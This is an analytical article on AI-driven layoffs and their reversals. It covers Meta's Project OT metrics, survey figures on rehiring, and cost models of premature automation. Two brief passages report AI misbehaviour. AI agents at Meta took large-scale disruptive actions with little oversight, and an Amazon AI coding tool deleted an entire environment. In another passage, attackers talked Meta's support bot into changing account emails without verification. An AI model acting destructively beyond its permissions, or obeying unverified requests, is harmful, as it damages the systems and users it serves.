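Stan reported that Meta laid off about 8,000 people, roughly 10% of its staff, on 20 May 2026 and moved another 7,000 into AI roles the same week. Together these changes affected nearly a fifth of the company, which is consistent with the 20% that *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'* (Sinkewicz, 2026) gives for the whole overhaul.

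Zuckerberg cancelled the wave of layoffs that Meta had planned for November before anyone had settled how many people would go. If the 25% projection covered both waves, the second would have removed about 15% of the original workforce, or 12,000 people. Gergely Orosz, the technology writer who tested Klarna's chatbot, guesses in his newsletter, *The Pulse*, that Meta was planning to lay off 30% to 40% of its staff in total.

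Meta confirmed to Reuters that Project OT existed and described it as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff to priorities such as producing training data for its AI models. It acknowledged that some scenarios shrank teams by up to 60%, but would not name the teams. According to Politis, Meta also said that it had left several major units out of these scenarios and had never intended to cut 60% of the whole company. Meta's reply doesn't contradict the main findings.

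### More code, but not many more features

Reuters obtained four internal measures of how Meta's engineering had changed in a year:

| Measure | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| New or upgraded features shipped to users | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Time staff spent responding to those incidents | +70% |

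Meta's engineers and AI agents were making 3.2 times as many code changes as a year before, but the company was shipping only 1.36 times as many features, so each feature took about 2.4 times as many code changes.

Most of the extra code may still have been useful. The two figures measure different things. A change to Meta's internal platforms, for example, may make its data centres cheaper to run without giving users anything new. An agent may also split work that an engineer would have submitted as one change into five smaller ones, which raises the count without adding any work.

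Meta had also been pressing its engineers to use AI. People Matters, citing documents seen by Business Insider, reported that Meta expected 65% of engineers in the organisation responsible for Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger to write more than three-quarters of their code with AI tools in the first half of 2026. Such a target can lead engineers to use AI for changes that were barely needed. So although the increase in code changes strongly suggests that staff were using the tools, it is weak evidence that the tools were helping.

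LeadDev's *Meta tried to shrink engineering teams around AI* (2026) credits the pods with the 220% increase. The figure covers changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure, whoever made them, so it can't show how productive the pods were.

A 36% rise in shipped features falls far short of what the most drastic version of Project OT needed. For four people to replace ten, each has to deliver 150% more than before. With a 36% increase, the four would deliver only about 54% of what the ten did. Meta could have kept its output steady with about 74% of its engineers, a cut of roughly a quarter.

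Even that estimate favors AI, because it assumes that Meta had the same number of engineers in both years, that AI caused the whole increase, and that the new features were as valuable as the old ones. It also leaves out the growing work of keeping existing services running.

### Did AI cause more incidents?

Major incidents rose by 40% between 2025 and 2026 while code changes more than tripled, so the number of incidents per code change fell by more than half, perhaps because many of the new changes were small. The number per shipped feature hardly changed. But staff still had more incidents to deal with, and each one took about 21% more of their time than before.

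Meta's own infrastructure teams blamed AI for some of the trouble. They cited "reliability warning signs" in a March post and wrote in another in April that AI agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". An agent can repeat a mistaken change across thousands of machines before anyone notices, whereas a person would probably stop after the first few failed.

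Staffing changes may explain part of the increase. Orosz writes that infrastructure and product teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to AI training work around the time of the layoffs. Some of these engineers were the only people who knew certain systems well. Without them, colleagues would take longer to fix a fault, even one caused by a person. But the March and April warnings came before the layoffs, so staff losses can't be the whole explanation.

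A few very bad incidents can also distort the total time spent. In December 2024 a single configuration change at Meta took more than 50 engineers and 28 hours to fix, according to a conference talk summary published by @Scale (2026). The speakers had built an AI agent that investigates such failures in Meta's recommendation systems. They report that it has handled more than 1,000 incidents and cut the time from detecting a problem to containing it by 60%. Both results can be true, because faster repairs in one part of the company can't make up for slower repairs everywhere else. Meta declined to comment to Reuters on the incident figures.

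In June hackers took over well-known Instagram accounts, including a dormant one from the Obama White House, by exploiting Meta's AI support bot. According to Orosz, they only had to ask the bot to replace the email address on an account. That change should have required a person or at least a proper identity check. The incident was a failure of a user-facing AI product and does not show that AI-written code was at fault.

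### Why Meta cancelled the second wave

Zuckerberg's reasons are unknown, but the order of events helps in weighing the two likeliest, an employee revolt and disappointing results.

Meta employees had been angry since March, when Reuters reported that the company was considering laying off 20% or more of its staff. They grew angrier when it decided to record keystrokes and mouse movements on American employees' computers to train AI agents. Many believed they were training their own replacements. Some confronted the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, and efforts to organise a union gained support.

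In Meta's half-year staff survey, the share of favourable responses fell from 74% to 55%. This is the best-known measure of staff anger, but it is less useful than it looks. If Meta ran the survey around the middle of the year, the results also reflected the reaction to the May layoffs, which happened after Zuckerberg had cancelled the November ones.

Meta's next steps are better evidence that morale mattered, because most of them would calm employees but do nothing to improve AI agents. Zuckerberg told staff that he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year", and in June he admitted in a memo that the company had made mistakes. Meta also paused the mouse tracking and let some engineers return from AI training work to their old teams.

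Executives also had reason to doubt the agents before May, because the infrastructure teams had already warned of problems. In July, Zuckerberg told employees that agents had not advanced as quickly as Meta's leaders expected, according to The News International's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg admits AI strategy 'miscalculated' after 8,000 layoffs* (2026). The Instagram takeovers, which some reports include among the plan's failures, happened too late to have influenced the decision.

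The two reasons probably reinforced each other. If the agents had been able to do the engineers' work, Meta could have tolerated a revolt, since it was trying to reduce its staff anyway. Because the agents could not, every capable engineer who resigned in anger was a loss. Weak results therefore look like the more basic cause, and the revolt may explain why Zuckerberg acted when he did.

Meta still went ahead with the May layoffs, probably because they were only hours away and Reuters had reported their date and size in April. Reuters had also reported that Meta planned more cuts later in the year, but these were six months off and had no settled size, so they were probably much easier to drop. Meta also intended to spend some of the savings on large pay packages for top AI engineers, which it could do whether or not the agents worked.

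In July 2026, Zuckerberg told staff he still expected agents to deliver more within three to six months, between October 2026 and January 2027. His assurance about layoffs covered only 2026.

### Output and results at other companies

Meta's figures are unusually stark, but other companies have also found that AI increases the amount of code more than anything else. DX, which sells tools for measuring software developers' work, studied more than 500 organisations. LeadDev reported that the median number of pull requests they completed each week rose by 37% in a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. Yet the share of time engineers spent building new capabilities stayed about the same, and DX's index of how easily developers can do their work fell from 67 to 65.

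The extra code in DX's data may still have been useful, because an engineer who spends the same 15 hours a week on new features may now finish more of them. To find out, DX would have to count what reached customers, as Meta did.

Part of the gap arises because writing code is only one step in delivering software. Suppose a team writes 100 changes a month and has time to review 140. If AI raises the number written to 320, the team can still review only 140, so it delivers at most 40% more. The other 180 changes wait, or the team approves them with little or no review. A manager who counts the changes written will think the team has tripled its productivity.

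Amazon seems to have checked its AI-assisted work too little. Its own AI coding tool caused at least two outages at its cloud computing business in 2025, in one case by deleting an entire coding environment, according to Futurism. In March 2026 Amazon's leaders admitted at a meeting that changes made with the help of AI were also disrupting its online shop, and promised more oversight of them. This is a rollback if engineers now have to approve changes that the software used to make alone, but not if they were already approving the changes and now check them more carefully.

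## How common are reversals?

The best-known reversals became known through leaks, unions and executives willing to talk, so they can't show how often companies hand work back. Surveys cover far more companies, but their figures range from 13% to 68%, largely because the sponsors counted different events and took percentages of different groups. The sponsors also sell products or advice that a company might buy if it feared it had cut staff too soon.

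### How many companies cut jobs because of AI?

Only companies that have cut jobs because of AI can reverse those cuts, and Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025) reports that 39% of business leaders had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI. Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, commissioned the survey from a research firm, Vitreous World. The firm questioned 1,163 senior leaders in eight countries in February and March 2025. They worked at organisations with at least 2,000 staff in North America, Britain and Ireland, or at least 500 in Australia, Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore, so the results are weak evidence about small companies.

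The share was lower in customer service. Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, and only 20% had cut agents because of AI. Most had kept staffing steady while supporting more customers. The two results are compatible because a senior leader can answer yes if any department cut jobs, while a head of customer service answers for one department. Gartner's 20% figure covers only cuts, not later rehiring.

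### Companies that regret their cuts

Of the leaders in Orgvue's survey who had made AI-related redundancies, 55% admitted making wrong decisions about them. A leader who dismissed the wrong ten people, or 20 when ten would have been enough, could admit this without wanting to undo the whole cut. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* goes further than Orgvue did, reporting that 55% called the cuts themselves the wrong decision. Neither version shows whether anyone got a job back.

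ITPro reports the same figure but attributes it to Forrester, saying that 55% of companies that cut staff in favour of automation regretted it. Forrester may be citing Orgvue, so the two figures shouldn't count as separate evidence.

### Companies that restored jobs

In April 2026, Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns money when companies hire, asked more than 2,000 American hiring managers about restored jobs. About 29% said their organisation had cut positions after introducing AI and later added them back. It is unclear whether this is 29% of all the managers or only of those whose organisations made cuts, a problem discussed below. TechSpot gives higher rates for finance (44%), human resources (35%) and technology (32%), with customer support somewhat lower. The lower rate for customer support is surprising because many of the famous cases come from customer service, but each field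 accounts for only part of the sample, so some of the differences could be chance.

*'AI rebounding'* (Hong, 2026) cites a July report in which Robert Half put the share at 32%, slightly above the earlier 29%. Both figures may come from the same survey, because CFO Brew's *Two-thirds of employers to increase hiring in H2* dates the polling for Robert Half's midyear report to April. The higher figure therefore may not show that reversals were becoming more common. The wording could explain the difference, since TechSpot describes the 29% as rehiring for exactly the same roles, while the 32% includes similar roles.

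Some of these companies may have been satisfied with their AI and restored jobs because business grew. For example, a company that automates half of its invoicing and then doubles its sales may refill the invoicing jobs even if the software works well. In the July report, 40% of the managers whose organisations had restored jobs said the work needed institutional knowledge that AI couldn't replace, while 39% cited increased business demand. Managers could give several reasons, so the share who restored jobs purely because of growth could be anywhere from zero to 39%. In Robert Half's Canadian survey, increased demand tied for the most common reason.

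A manager can also say yes whether the company restored one job or all of them. Careerminds, a company that promotes its own software for mapping employees' skills, asked how many jobs came back. According to Innovative Human Capital, Careerminds surveyed 600 HR leaders on 12–14 February 2026, all of whom had made layoffs in the previous year. Among companies with AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had rehired for between a quarter and a half of the jobs they had cut, and 35.6% had rehired for more than half. That means 68% had refilled at least a quarter of the jobs, more than twice the share that had restored any in Robert Half's survey. The gap seems too large to be explained by HR leaders seeing hiring across a whole company, while a hiring manager may not know about jobs restored elsewhere.

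The claim that companies usually reverse quickly also comes from Careerminds. In its survey, 52.1% of HR leaders said their organisation had rehired within six months. People often attribute the claim to Robert Half because articles such as *The AI Layoff Boomerang*, a blog post by the software vendor Rework, give the two firms' figures without separating them. Rework adds that fewer than 2% of companies waited more than a year.

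Careerminds' sample makes quick reversals look more typical than they are. Everyone surveyed had made layoffs within the past 12 months, so few could have waited longer than that to rehire for those jobs. A company that cut jobs in December 2025 and refills them in 2027 would count in the February 2026 survey as not having rehired.

### Workers whose employers asked them back

*AI Rebounding* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an online survey of 2,036 employed adults (1,029 in the United States and 1,007 in the United Kingdom), which the research firm Propeller Insights ran for SHL, an employment-test firm, in June and July 2026. In the United States, 19% said that AI had replaced them and that the same employer had later asked them back, compared with 13% in the United Kingdom. These figures cover invitations to return, and some workers will have refused or failed to agree terms (about half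 wanted a substantial pay rise).

The American figure is far too high if it means people who lost their jobs. The United States has roughly 160 million employed people, and 19% of them is about 30 million. Official figures quoted in James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* show that American employers laid off or discharged 1.9 million people in March 2026. At that rate, it would take about 16 months to reach 30 million, even if AI caused every layoff and employers later reversed them all.

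Sampling error can't explain the gap, since SmarterArticles gives a margin of only five percentage points. Some respondents may have answered carelessly. Others may have understood "replaced" broadly and counted a task or shift that software took over for a while. A Starbucks barista who stopped counting milk in 2025 and started again in 2026 might reasonably have said yes. If so, the survey may include real rollbacks that involved no layoffs, but the answers don't show how many.

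### A percentage of whom?

The 55% is a share of the 39%, so it represents about 21% of everyone Orgvue asked, or roughly 250 of the 1,163 leaders. Orgvue's title applies it to all businesses. Even the 21% may be too high, because Workplace Insight's *Half of businesses who have made people redundant in favour of AI* describes the 39% as a share only of leaders whose firms had deployed AI. If 80% of the firms had done so, the 21% would fall to 17%.

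Robert Half has described its result in two incompatible ways. *Navigating the AI era* gives the figure as three in ten of those who eliminated positions, but *The AI hiring paradox* gives it as three in ten employers, and the Fortune essay about rehiring Jonathan repeats that version. Both can be true only if every employer in the survey had eliminated positions after introducing AI, which is not believable. The narrower version is almost certainly right, because Hong describes the later 32% as a share of managers whose organisations had made such cuts.

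The rate of reversals depends heavily on whether it is measured among all employers or only those that made AI-related cuts. If 39% of employers made such cuts, as in Orgvue's survey, and three in ten of those restored jobs, then about 12% of all employers have done so. If only 20% made cuts, as in Gartner's survey, the share is 6%. Both estimates are rough because they combine figures from different groups of companies, but they are far below 30%.

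| Survey | What happened | Reported share | Share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgvue | Leader admits wrong decisions about AI-related redundancies | 55% of leaders who made them | About 21% |
| Robert Half | Organisation restored some or all of the jobs | About 30% of organisations that cut them | 6–12%, if 20–39% made cuts |
| Careerminds | Organisation refilled at least a quarter of the jobs | 68% of those with AI-led layoffs | Unclear, and only organisations with recent layoffs took part |
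| SHL | Employer asked worker to return | 19% in the US, 13% in the UK | The same |

The headline of Hong's article misreports SHL's figure as nearly 20% of "U.S. workers replaced by AI", when it is 19% of all American respondents. SHL's survey can't provide the rate among replaced workers, because it covered only people with jobs. It missed anyone whom AI had replaced and who was still out of work in June 2026, and those people are the least likely to have heard from their old employer.

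Robert Half's figure is the most useful of the four for estimating how often companies reverse job cuts, because it covers jobs that actually came back and uses a large sample. However, Robert Half is a staffing firm, so it has a commercial interest in reporting that its customers need staff.

### Forecasts by Gartner and Forrester

Articles often cite forecasts alongside these surveys as if both were results. Gartner and Forrester sell research and advice to executives who are deciding how many people to employ, so their forecasts also serve as advertising for their services.

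Gartner predicted in a February 2026 press release that half of companies with AI-attributed job cuts will rehire by 2027, under different job titles. The release's title limits the prediction to customer service staff. Gartner published the forecast with its survey of 321 service leaders, but the survey measured how many companies cut staff, which can't show how many will rehire. The release gives no other basis for the 50% and refers clients to a fuller report.

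Gartner published its June 2025 forecast about abandoned staff cuts alongside a poll of 163 service leaders, 95% of whom planned to retain human agents. That result doesn't show that they had abandoned cuts, because a company that goes from 1,000 agents to 100 still retains human agents.

In October 2026 Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 companies would rehire 30% of the employees they had dismissed and replaced with AI, often at a higher cost. The title adds the condition that organisations don't overhaul their workforce planning. In June Gartner (2026) had written "up to 30%", but by September Gartner (2026) was predicting 30% outright. According to SmarterArticles, Gartner analyst Tori Paulman told Computerworld that this is an average and that the figure for large enterprises is closer to 40%. This doesn't explain how Gartner arrived at the 30%.

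Gartner's forecasts about companies and employees can both come true. Suppose ten companies each cut 100 jobs, and five of them later refill 60 each. Half the companies have rehired, and 30% of the jobs have come back. If those five refill only one job each, half the companies have still rehired, but only 0.5% of the jobs have come back. The Tom's Guide headline *Half of AI job cuts will be reversed by 2027* therefore predicts much more than Gartner did.

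In late 2025, Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecast that companies would quietly reverse half of the layoffs they attributed to AI, with the jobs returning offshore or at lower wages. The public summary doesn't explain the method, and the full report is available only to clients. Forrester's *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* later restated the forecast as "over half". The headline of TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* presents the reversals as already happening. The forecast will be hard to check because companies that reverse layoffs quietly leave little public evidence.

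Many of the reversals Forrester expects would not be rollbacks, because no AI system would have done the work in the first place. ITPro quotes Forrester's report as predicting that companies will give much of the work to cheaper workers "under the guise of AI".

Employers may often blame AI for layoffs it did not cause. In January, Gartner (2026) attributed only 1% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 to AI making employees more productive. Employers blamed AI for 21% of the cuts they announced from January to November 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in a Chinese news report, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The periods and methods differ, and AI improved a good deal in between. Still, the gap is wide enough that even an accurate forecast of rehiring could greatly overstate how much work returns from AI to people, because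 AI may never have taken over much of that work.

### Payroll records and official statistics

Personnel records don't rely on people's explanations of why something happened. The closest available check on Gartner's 30% is Visier's data, which show that employers rehire about 5.3% of the people they lay off. If Gartner means that the same people will return, its prediction is almost six times the usual rate. Visier told Axios that the rate had been fairly stable since 2018 and had recently risen, but that it was hard to tell why. The records cover all layoffs, not just those related to AI. They also miss companies that fill an old job with someone new, so the rehiring rate could stay flat while reversals increased.

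Challenger's monthly count of announced job cuts helps estimate how many cuts could be reversed. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). CFi.CN reports that employers attributed 20,992 of these to AI, bringing the total attributed to AI to 142,393 for the year and 214,218 since 2023. Challenger relies on the reasons employers give, and it counts announcements, not rehires.

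It is too early to measure a final rate of reversal. Two-thirds of AI-attributed cuts since 2023 came in the first eleven months of 2026, and about a tenth came in November alone. Many of the companies have had little time to find out whether the cuts were a mistake. The share of cuts that companies have reversed could therefore rise over the next year or two even if employers become no more likely to change their minds.

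National employment statistics are too coarse to show how common reversals are. AI-attributed cuts averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026, less than 1% of the 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March. If employers refilled half of those 13,000 jobs, they would add about 6,500 hires a month, or about 0.1% of the total, which James and Pendell put at 5.5 million. That increase would be too small to notice among the labour market's normal fluctuations.

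Comparing surveys by staffing firms with surveys by other firms can at least help show whether a sponsor influences the results. S&P Global asked companies around the world how AI investment would affect their employment over the next 12 months. The share expecting an increase was 2 percentage points lower than the share expecting a decrease. Robert Half, a staffing firm, asked American hiring managers a similar question about the next two years, and 54% expected AI to increase headcount while 23% expected a decrease. The difference in country and period may explain some of the gap, but Robert Half's result was much more favourable to staffing firms. S&P Global's question can't detect reversals, because a company that dismisses ten people and then hires ten would report no change.

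Job advertisements could reveal reversals that companies don't announce, but only if someone matched each new advertisement to a job the company had cut. Total hiring figures can't distinguish reversals from other recruitment. A Recruiting News Network article on a "major hiring reversal" lists companies that rehired people they had cut alongside companies that moved from layoffs to recruitment. The list includes IBM, whose entry-level hiring is mostly not a reversal. Matching by job title would miss many reversals if Gartner is right that companies will bring the work back under new titles.

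## Why do companies cut staff before the AI can do the work?

Many companies cut staff because of what they expect AI to do rather than what it already does. Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives and published the results in Harvard Business Review in January 2026. According to Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, 39% of the executives said their organisations had made small or moderate cuts in anticipation of AI, and 21% had made large ones. Another 29% were hiring fewer people. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use.

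### How many cuts come early?

Davenport and Srinivasan's own advisory firm promoted the survey in the Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026). The "thirty times" figure compares the 60% that made early cuts of any size with the 2% that made large cuts after implementation. Comparing only large cuts gives 21% against 2%, or about ten to one. The published figures leave out small cuts after implementation, so readers can't calculate the ratio for cuts of all sizes. The report describes the early cuts as "actual or planned", according to HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, so some may not have happened yet.

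The four answers add up to 91%, which suggests each executive could choose only one. If so, a company that cut 50 jobs before the software worked and 50 more afterward would appear in only one group. The survey covered 11 countries and 32 industries, but its backers have a commercial interest in the subject. The institute advises companies on getting value from AI, and its sponsor is Scaled Agile, according to ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven’t Realized Yet*. Scaled Agile sells a management system and AI training, and the report recommends more training.

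Other surveys show far fewer cuts. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), only 14% of respondents at organisations that use AI said it had reduced their total workforce over the past year. This figure probably excludes reductions of less than 3%, because the smallest decrease respondents could choose was 3% to 10%. In Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026), 9% of chief executives of large American companies planned to reduce their workforce in 2026 because of AI investments, while 55% expected AI to increase their hiring. Davenport and Srinivasan's 60% probably includes many cuts too small to change a company's total headcount.

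McKinsey's survey is still good evidence that executives expect too much too soon. In mid-2025, 32% of respondents predicted that AI would shrink their workforce within a year, more than twice the share that reported a reduction in 2026. The 552 people who answered in both years showed the same pattern, so a change in the sample doesn't explain the gap. Even more of them, 39%, then predicted a reduction by mid-2027. Most of those who overestimated in 2025 did no harm because they didn't act on the forecast, but a company that had dismissed people because of it would have been short of staff.

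### Savings targets

In *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*, Hoque, Davenport and Scade recommend that companies break each role into tasks, find out where AI improves performance and redesign the work accordingly. A company that starts with a headcount target decides how many jobs to cut before it knows what AI can do. Suppose head office tells a billing department of 50 people to save 20% with AI, so the manager has to cut ten jobs. If the software turns out to handle only a tenth of the work, the remaining 40 people have to do the work of 45.

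Some companies also measure AI's return in a way that makes a premature cut look like a success. Among business leaders who say they wouldn't hesitate to cut jobs, 54% track that return by the reduction in payroll costs (*Inside the C-suite*). Payroll costs fall when people leave, whether or not the software does their work.

Most companies buy AI mainly for reasons other than cutting labour costs. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 finance executives in the United States between November 2025 and January 2026. On a scale from 0 (not a motive) to 4 (extremely important), the executives rated reducing labour costs at 2.0 on average and improving production efficiency at 2.9. Executives may prefer to cite efficiency even when they mean labour costs. But large companies (at least 500 employees) rated reducing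 labour costs at 2.3, compared with 1.9 for small ones. Large companies also expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7% in 2026, whereas small companies expected almost no change. Payroll targets therefore seem to be mainly a large-company problem, and Meta's Project OT is an extreme case.

### Do investors reward AI layoffs?

Managers expect investors to welcome AI-related job cuts, but on average investors don't. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American public companies over five years. Ma (2026) reports in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* that the average share-price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero. According to Fortune (2025), Goldman Sachs analysts found that share prices fell by an average of 2% at companies that attributed recent layoffs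 to benign causes, such as restructuring driven by automation.

Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026) cites a count by the broadcaster CNBC in which 13 of 23 companies that had tied layoffs to AI were trading below their share price on the day of the announcement. That is barely more than half, and without a comparison with similar companies, it could easily be chance.

The reaction can be near zero even when investors take layoffs into account, because concern that business is weak can offset the good news that costs will fall. Investors may also have expected the cuts.

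Managers could keep expecting investors to reward AI-related cuts because the exceptions, when share prices do rise, are memorable. Shares in Block, a payments company, jumped when it announced such cuts. Managers also face pressure before any announcement. Ma argues that those who have spent heavily on AI need to show a return, and that cutting payroll produces one quickly. New products or better service take longer to show up in the accounts.

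### Fear of falling behind

Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Work Forward cites a survey by the consultancy BCG in which half of 604 chief executives believed that keeping their job depended on getting AI right by 2026. An executive in that position may find it safer to cut too early along with everyone else than to wait alone, because no single executive stands out if the cuts fail everywhere.

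Competition can push companies to automate too much even if nobody is afraid. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which laid-off workers are also customers. Suppose that replacing $100 of wages with AI saves a company $70, and that the worker's lost income reduces the industry's sales by $35. A monopoly would bear the whole $35 loss. If ten equal companies share the market, the one that replaces the worker loses only $3.50, and its nine rivals lose the rest.

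In the model, *s* is the saving per automated task, *ℓ* is the lost spending, *N* is the number of companies, and *k* measures how quickly tasks become harder to automate. Each company maximises its own profit by automating a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, but their joint profit would be highest at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. With the numbers above, the numerators are $66.50 and $35, so each company automates 1.9 times as much as would be best for all ten, if neither share reaches 100%. No company gains by holding back alone, because its rivals' cuts would still reduce its revenue.

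The model shows why an industry might cut too many jobs even after the technology works. It doesn't explain premature cuts, because it assumes that AI does every task as well as a worker. It also doesn't describe companies copying each other, since each company's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do.

### Paying for the AI

Some of the companies Ma studied laid people off to free up money for AI before they invested in it. The size of such a cut depends on how much the company expects AI to cost, not on how much work the software can do. The laid-off employees' tasks remain, and unless the company drops them, it has to hope that the AI will be ready before the lack of staff causes trouble.

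Only a minority of companies spend enough on AI for the cost to be a reason to cut staff. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, the median large company expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, and the median small one $12,500. Even $300,000 is only about the cost of a few employees. But roughly 30% of large companies expected to spend over $1 million, and a few very big spenders raised the average for all companies to $8.3 million. Paying for AI is therefore a plausible reason for layoffs at a company like Meta, but not at a typical insurer or retailer.

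### The costs a manager doesn't see

Suppose a company handles 100,000 customer contacts a month. Each contact costs $5 if an employee handles it and $1 if software does. If employees would fail 5% of customers and the software fails 15%, automation adds failures in 10% of contacts. Each extra failure costs the company $20 in repeat calls, refunds, complaints and lost customers.

Employees would cost $500,000 a month. If the company automates every contact, the result depends on the rate of extra failures:

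| Extra failures | Automated contacts | Cost of extra failures | Saving in the manager's budget | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| 20% | $100,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| 25% | $100,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 | −$100,000 |

Automation saves $4 per contact and each failure costs $20, so the saving disappears when 20% of automated contacts fail. If a failure cost $40, the limit would be 10%. The limit would be much lower for a bank that mishandles fraud reports than for a shop that gives the wrong opening hours.

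The manager of the automated service sees a saving of $400,000 in every row because the service's budget records only the $5 and the $1. Refunds may appear in another department's accounts, and repeat calls that reach an employee may count toward another team's workload. Lost customers don't show up until sales fall months later, when the drop could have many other causes. A manager who earns a bonus for staying within budget has little reason to look for these costs.

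Software vendors' usual measures don't show whether the AI can do the work. Containment rates count it as a success when a customer gives up. IBM advertises a figure of 94% for its human resources chatbot, which a buyer could easily read as the share of problems solved.

Failures can even increase the reported saving. If 20,000 of the customers in the example contact the software a second time, it handles 120,000 contacts instead of 100,000. A manager who credits the software with saving $4 per contact will report a saving of $480,000, although the company has saved nothing. Klarna's chief executive described a similar imbalance when he said cost had been too dominant in how the company organised its customer service.

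### Automation that replaces workers but adds little

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so" automation for technology that displaces workers without raising productivity much. A company will adopt a machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker. The worker loses the job however small the saving, but the benefit to everyone else depends on its size. A large saving can lower prices, which leaves customers with more to spend and creates work elsewhere, but a tiny one has almost no such effect.

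In the customer service example, an extra failure rate of 19% adds $3.80 to the $1 cost of each automated contact, bringing the true cost to $4.80, only 20 cents less than an employee's. This so-so automation is still profitable. Each month, replacing the whole team would save $20,000 and eliminate $500,000 worth of paid work.

At 21%, the true cost is $5.20 and the company loses money. Acemoglu and Restrepo's idea doesn't cover this case, because a company that knew its costs would keep the employees. A manager who sees only the $1 can't tell whether the system is very good, so-so, or losing money.

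### Gartner's study of layoffs and returns

Job cuts do not appear to be a reliable way to profit from AI. In the third quarter of 2025, Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion that were testing or using AI agents or other forms of advanced automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions, and the rate was nearly the same among those with higher returns on the technology as among those with small gains or losses.

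One explanation is that costs such as those in the example cancelled out the payroll savings. Another is that companies with poor returns cut staff to compensate, which would hide any benefit that cuts brought elsewhere. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations. Some of the companies were only running pilots, so they had little return to report yet.

Gartner's release also leaves out the size of the reductions, so a company that cut 1% of its staff counts the same as one that cut 30%. It doesn't give the rates for each group either. If the groups were equal in size, a difference of up to about eight percentage points could be due to chance. The executives rated their own returns, and Gartner sells advice on investing in people's skills, the alternative it recommends.

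The finding is evidence against the belief that layoffs separate successful users of AI from unsuccessful ones, but it doesn't show that layoffs reduce returns. The headline of *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) describes layoffs driven by automation as "failing to generate returns", which is a stronger claim than a missing correlation supports.

Ma suggests that layoffs might do harm by worsening how employees feel about AI. He and his colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that comments about AI became much more negative after a company announced AI-related layoffs. Companies whose employees felt worse about AI also tended to be less productive. Staff who fear for their jobs may well avoid AI tools or hide what they learn from them. But low productivity could also cause the negative feelings, since employees of a struggling company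 have more reason to be gloomy about everything.

### AI-washing

Some managers admit to AI-washing, or blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes. In a survey of 1,000 hiring managers by the careers site Resume.org, 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining cuts because it "plays better with stakeholders" than admitting to budget constraints, People Matters reported. The survey is better evidence of how managers explained the cuts than of why companies made them, since hiring managers don't always know the reasons. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has acknowledged that technology executives often use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway, according to AI Weekly (cited in *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X*, 2026).

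Headcount figures also suggest that AI explains only part of the recent cuts. S&P Global found that 83% of the companies in its index of 1,200 large firms had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. In McKinsey's survey, only 14% of respondents said AI had helped shrink their workforce. The samples and periods differ, but the gap is so wide that many of the companies in the index must have cut staff for other reasons, such as weak demand or earlier overhiring.

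Blaming layoffs on AI makes a company look modern rather than short of money. Work Forward suggests that some chief executives also do it to scare the remaining staff into using AI. If Ma is right about how employees react, scaring them is likely to backfire.

AI-washing makes premature automation look more common than it is. An executive who cut jobs to save money may say in a survey that the cuts were made in anticipation of AI, and some of the 60% that Davenport and Srinivasan report could be such cases.

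The two motives are hard to separate in practice because a company can have both. A retailer with falling sales may need to cut 200 jobs and also hope that a chatbot will do the work. The clearest sign of AI-washing is that a company cut jobs without having an AI system in use or in development to do that work.

### The case for moving early

Waiting until AI works perfectly also costs companies money. In the example, a system with 10% extra failures saves $200,000 a month, so a company that delays it for a year, hoping for a better one, gives up $2.4 million in savings.

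Starting at a loss can even make sense if using the system is what improves it. Suppose the extra failure rate starts at 25% and falls by one percentage point a month as staff find and correct the software's wrong answers. The company loses $300,000 over the first five months, breaks even in the sixth and recovers the loss by the end of the eleventh. A competitor that waits a year and then starts at 25% will be a year behind.

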